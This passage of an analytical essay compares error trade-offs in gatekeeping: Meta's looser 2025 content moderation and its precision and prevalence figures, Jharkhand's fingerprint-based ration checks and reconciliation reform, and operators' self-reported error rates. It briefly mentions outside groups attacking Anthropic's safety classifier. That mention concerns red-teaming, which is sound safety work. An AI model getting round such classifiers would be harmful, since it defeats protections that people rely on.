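In January 2025, Meta decided to rely more on user reports to find less serious violations on Facebook and Instagram, while its software would keep searching for illegal and very harmful posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes.

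In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 wrongly removed posts daily. By the end of March 2025, Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction was more than 75%.

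A company can halve its wrongful removals by removing half as many posts, so its "precision", the share of removals that are correct, also matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta had wrongly removed fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% to 92% on both platforms by mid-2026.

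These figures suggest that much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less. Suppose the share of US removals that were mistaken fell from 15% to 10% while the number of mistakes fell by 75%. For every 100 posts that Meta used to remove, 15 of them harmless, it would now remove about 38, about 4 of them harmless. It would avoid about 11 mistakes and leave up about 51 posts that it used to remove correctly, or between 4 and 5 per mistake avoided. This is only an illustration, because Meta reported the fall in mistakes for the US but the share of removals that were correct for the whole world. But Meta did say it acted on fewer posts in a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of them before users complained.

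### What more people saw

Meta estimates what its gate misses by sampling what people see, and publishes the result as the "prevalence" of rule-breaking material. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These increases equal roughly 100 and 250 more views per million, respectively. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of such posts in March, and the rise in violent content partly to more people sharing it and partly to its own work on reducing mistakes.

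Most other categories hardly changed. This is the best evidence in Meta's favour, since it suggests that many of the posts Meta stopped removing had few viewers or that user reports dealt with them. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused the company of spinning the changes as a victory.

The later figures for violent content are larger, but they are hard to interpret because the reasons for the changes differ.

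| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which altered how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
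| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figures for the last two quarters of 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Violent content appears to have tripled since the policy changed, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of the increase is real. Meta made its clearest admission about the second quarter of 2025, when it blamed its own looser gate and said it had taken measures to limit the effect.

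Bullying is even harder to measure. The bullying figure in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers only posts that a reviewer can judge without deeper context. A joke about a nickname may look harmless to a stranger but be cruel to the person it targets. The figure also gives more weight to posts with more views, although a post that only thirty classmates see can seriously harm one of them.

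Meta made an exception for teenagers and continued to hide bullying from them automatically, so it treated a false allowance as worse when the person exposed to it is young. For adults, the change shifted some of the harm from people who post to people who read, who also had to do more of the reporting.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. The state of Jharkhand began requiring households to pass a fingerprint or similar check against Aadhaar, the national identity number, before collecting their rations. The check was meant to reduce "leakage", the gap between the grain the state supplies to dealers and the grain households receive. A false block occurs when the check stops an entitled household from collecting its ration.

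Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) evaluated the check with a randomised trial in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, which none of the technology companies had done for their policies. They compared 87 randomly chosen blocks, or sub-districts, that introduced the check first with 45 that introduced it later. In the trial, the check alone did not reduce leakage, but it left some entitled people without rations and made collecting food more troublesome, especially for vulnerable groups.

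An earlier survey of 890 households in 32 villages, by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues, had reached the same conclusion, which they called "pain without gain". Their rejoinder to the trial's researchers, Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, explains why the check achieved so little. About a fifth of the grain was still leaking in early 2017, but fake ration cards made up at most 3% of the total. Many dealers stole by giving households less grain than they were due, which a fingerprint check doesn't prevent.

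The gate was therefore strict about fake cards, which were rare, but did nothing to stop dealers giving short measure, which was common. If the check caught every fake card but failed for 5% of genuine cardholders, then with 3 fake cards in 100 it would turn away about 5 genuine households for every 3 fake ones. A false block could even create leakage, because the state kept sending grain for people who had not collected it and the dealer could sell their share.

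Drèze and colleagues report that widows, the elderly and manual workers had the most trouble with the fingerprint check. Rough fingerprints may fail to match no matter how often someone tries, so the check repeatedly rejected the same people by mistake.

### The reform that cut off supplies

In July 2017, Jharkhand added a second reform called reconciliation. The state would use the electronic records to work out how much undistributed grain each dealer should still have, and subtract that from the next delivery. A dealer who received 20 kg for a woman and never gave it to her would get 20 kg less the following month. This made it harder for dealers to profit from food that people had not collected, which had been the weakness in the first reform.

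The state also applied the rule to past months. According to the records, by the end of June the average dealer in the first 87 blocks should have had over 7,700 kg in stock, about a month's supply, but many dealers no longer had it. Deliveries to those blocks fell by about 38% on average, and some dealers told their customers that no food had arrived. In the first month, the number of people who received nothing rose by 1.6 million, equal to 13% of all beneficiaries in those blocks.

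Over the four months of the reform, about 49% of the reduction in deliveries came out of households' rations, and the rest came from dealers and counted as reduced leakage. The reform was therefore worthwhile only if a kilo stolen by a dealer was almost as bad as a kilo lost by a poor household entitled to it. Dealers and households both complained, and the government suspended the policy. It tried again in August 2018, after the study had ended.

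Muralidharan and colleagues write that corruption fell under the two reforms, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze and colleagues dispute the claim that corruption fell. The randomised comparison showed no fall in leakage, and the later fall comes from comparing the same areas before and after reconciliation. They also argue that the state mostly recovered grain that dealers had accumulated earlier, which it could do only once. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation, but they described the effects as short-lived in their own paper.

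A better-managed reform might have done less harm. The other 45 blocks had used fingerprint checks for only two months, so their dealers had less missing stock to account for, and the disruption there was less serious. Muralidharan and colleagues inferred that the reform might have reduced leakage without hurting households if dealers had not been charged for past months. Drèze and colleagues consider that too speculative, and no one tested it. Still, the charges probably made things worse.

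Reconciliation also removed an informal safeguard. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow whose fingerprints don't register. Before the reform, her dealer could give her rice anyway because the state was paying for it. Afterwards, he would have had to cover the missing rice himself. The written rule didn't change, but fewer people had a reason to make exceptions to it.

### When the operator counts its own mistakes

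An operator that reports its own error rates has an interest in making them look low. In 2017, for example, the state of Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar numbers, and at different times it gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. It counted the removal of these "fake" cards as fraud prevented and listed it among its achievements. Household surveys by Muralidharan and colleagues later indicated that most of the cancellations were false blocks, because the cards belonged to real families, who tended to be poorer and less educated than others. According to Drèze and colleagues, the affected families included that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

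The companies' figures deserve suspicion for the same reason, though some deserve less than others. Meta decides what breaks its rules, labels the samples and chooses when to change the method. In March 2026 it said that AI tools would help to measure prevalence in its next reports. If those tools resemble the ones that remove posts, they may miss the same violations. Meta's admissions that its own changes increased violent content, and that a bug briefly more than doubled its mistaken removals in late 2025, are more credible than its claims of success because it had little to gain from making them.

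Anthropic's comparison of its four systems likewise weakens the company's headline claim about refusals. Anthropic thanked the British and American government institutes for AI security and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but the published count of attacks is Anthropic's own. YouTube's appeal figures are slightly more independent, because uploaders choose which decisions to contest. A senior YouTube reviewer who didn't make the original decision then rules on each appeal.

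Outside auditors could check false blocks fairly easily. With a random sample of 1,000 removed posts, they could estimate a precision of 91% to within about two percentage points. False allowances take far more work to check because they are rare among the posts that remain. To estimate a prevalence of 0.2% to within a tenth of its value, an auditor would have to label about 190,000 randomly chosen views. Auditors would also need access to removed posts and the right to apply their own reading of the rules.

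### When a stricter default is worth it

YouTube's experience supports the expectation that a stricter gate makes more false blocks, and Meta's supports the expectation that a looser one lets more harm through. Neither case shows whether the old or new balance was better, because YouTube did not report the harm it prevented, and Meta measured false blocks in removals but false allowances in views. Comparing Meta's two errors requires a judgment about how many views of a violent video are as bad as one wrongly deleted post.

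Jharkhand's first reform shows that a stricter check does not always reduce losses. It increased false blocks but left leakage unchanged, because the new check did not cover the way most of the grain went missing. The state had already reduced leakage by other means. Drèze and colleagues cite estimates that it fell from 80% to 85% of the grain in the early 2000s to about 20% by early 2017. They credit reforms such as computerised records and telling people what they were entitled to, which reduced both theft and wrongful exclusion.

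The case for refusing by default also depends on whether the mistake can be undone. YouTube can restore a video and a scientist can rephrase a question, although this takes time. But a family refused its ration last month has already gone without that food, and a company can't take back instructions for a weapon. The same rule for weighing errors can therefore support a strict default for weapons questions and a lenient one for food. Under the lenient default, the dealer hands over the ration when the fingerprint reader fails, and the state investigates afterwards.

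We can't tell from these cases what a stricter default would do in a different system, but an operator can often find out before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic first measured its new classifier on a month of live traffic. Jharkhand could have recorded failed fingerprint checks for a month while dealers kept handing out food, then visited a sample of those households to see which claimants were real.
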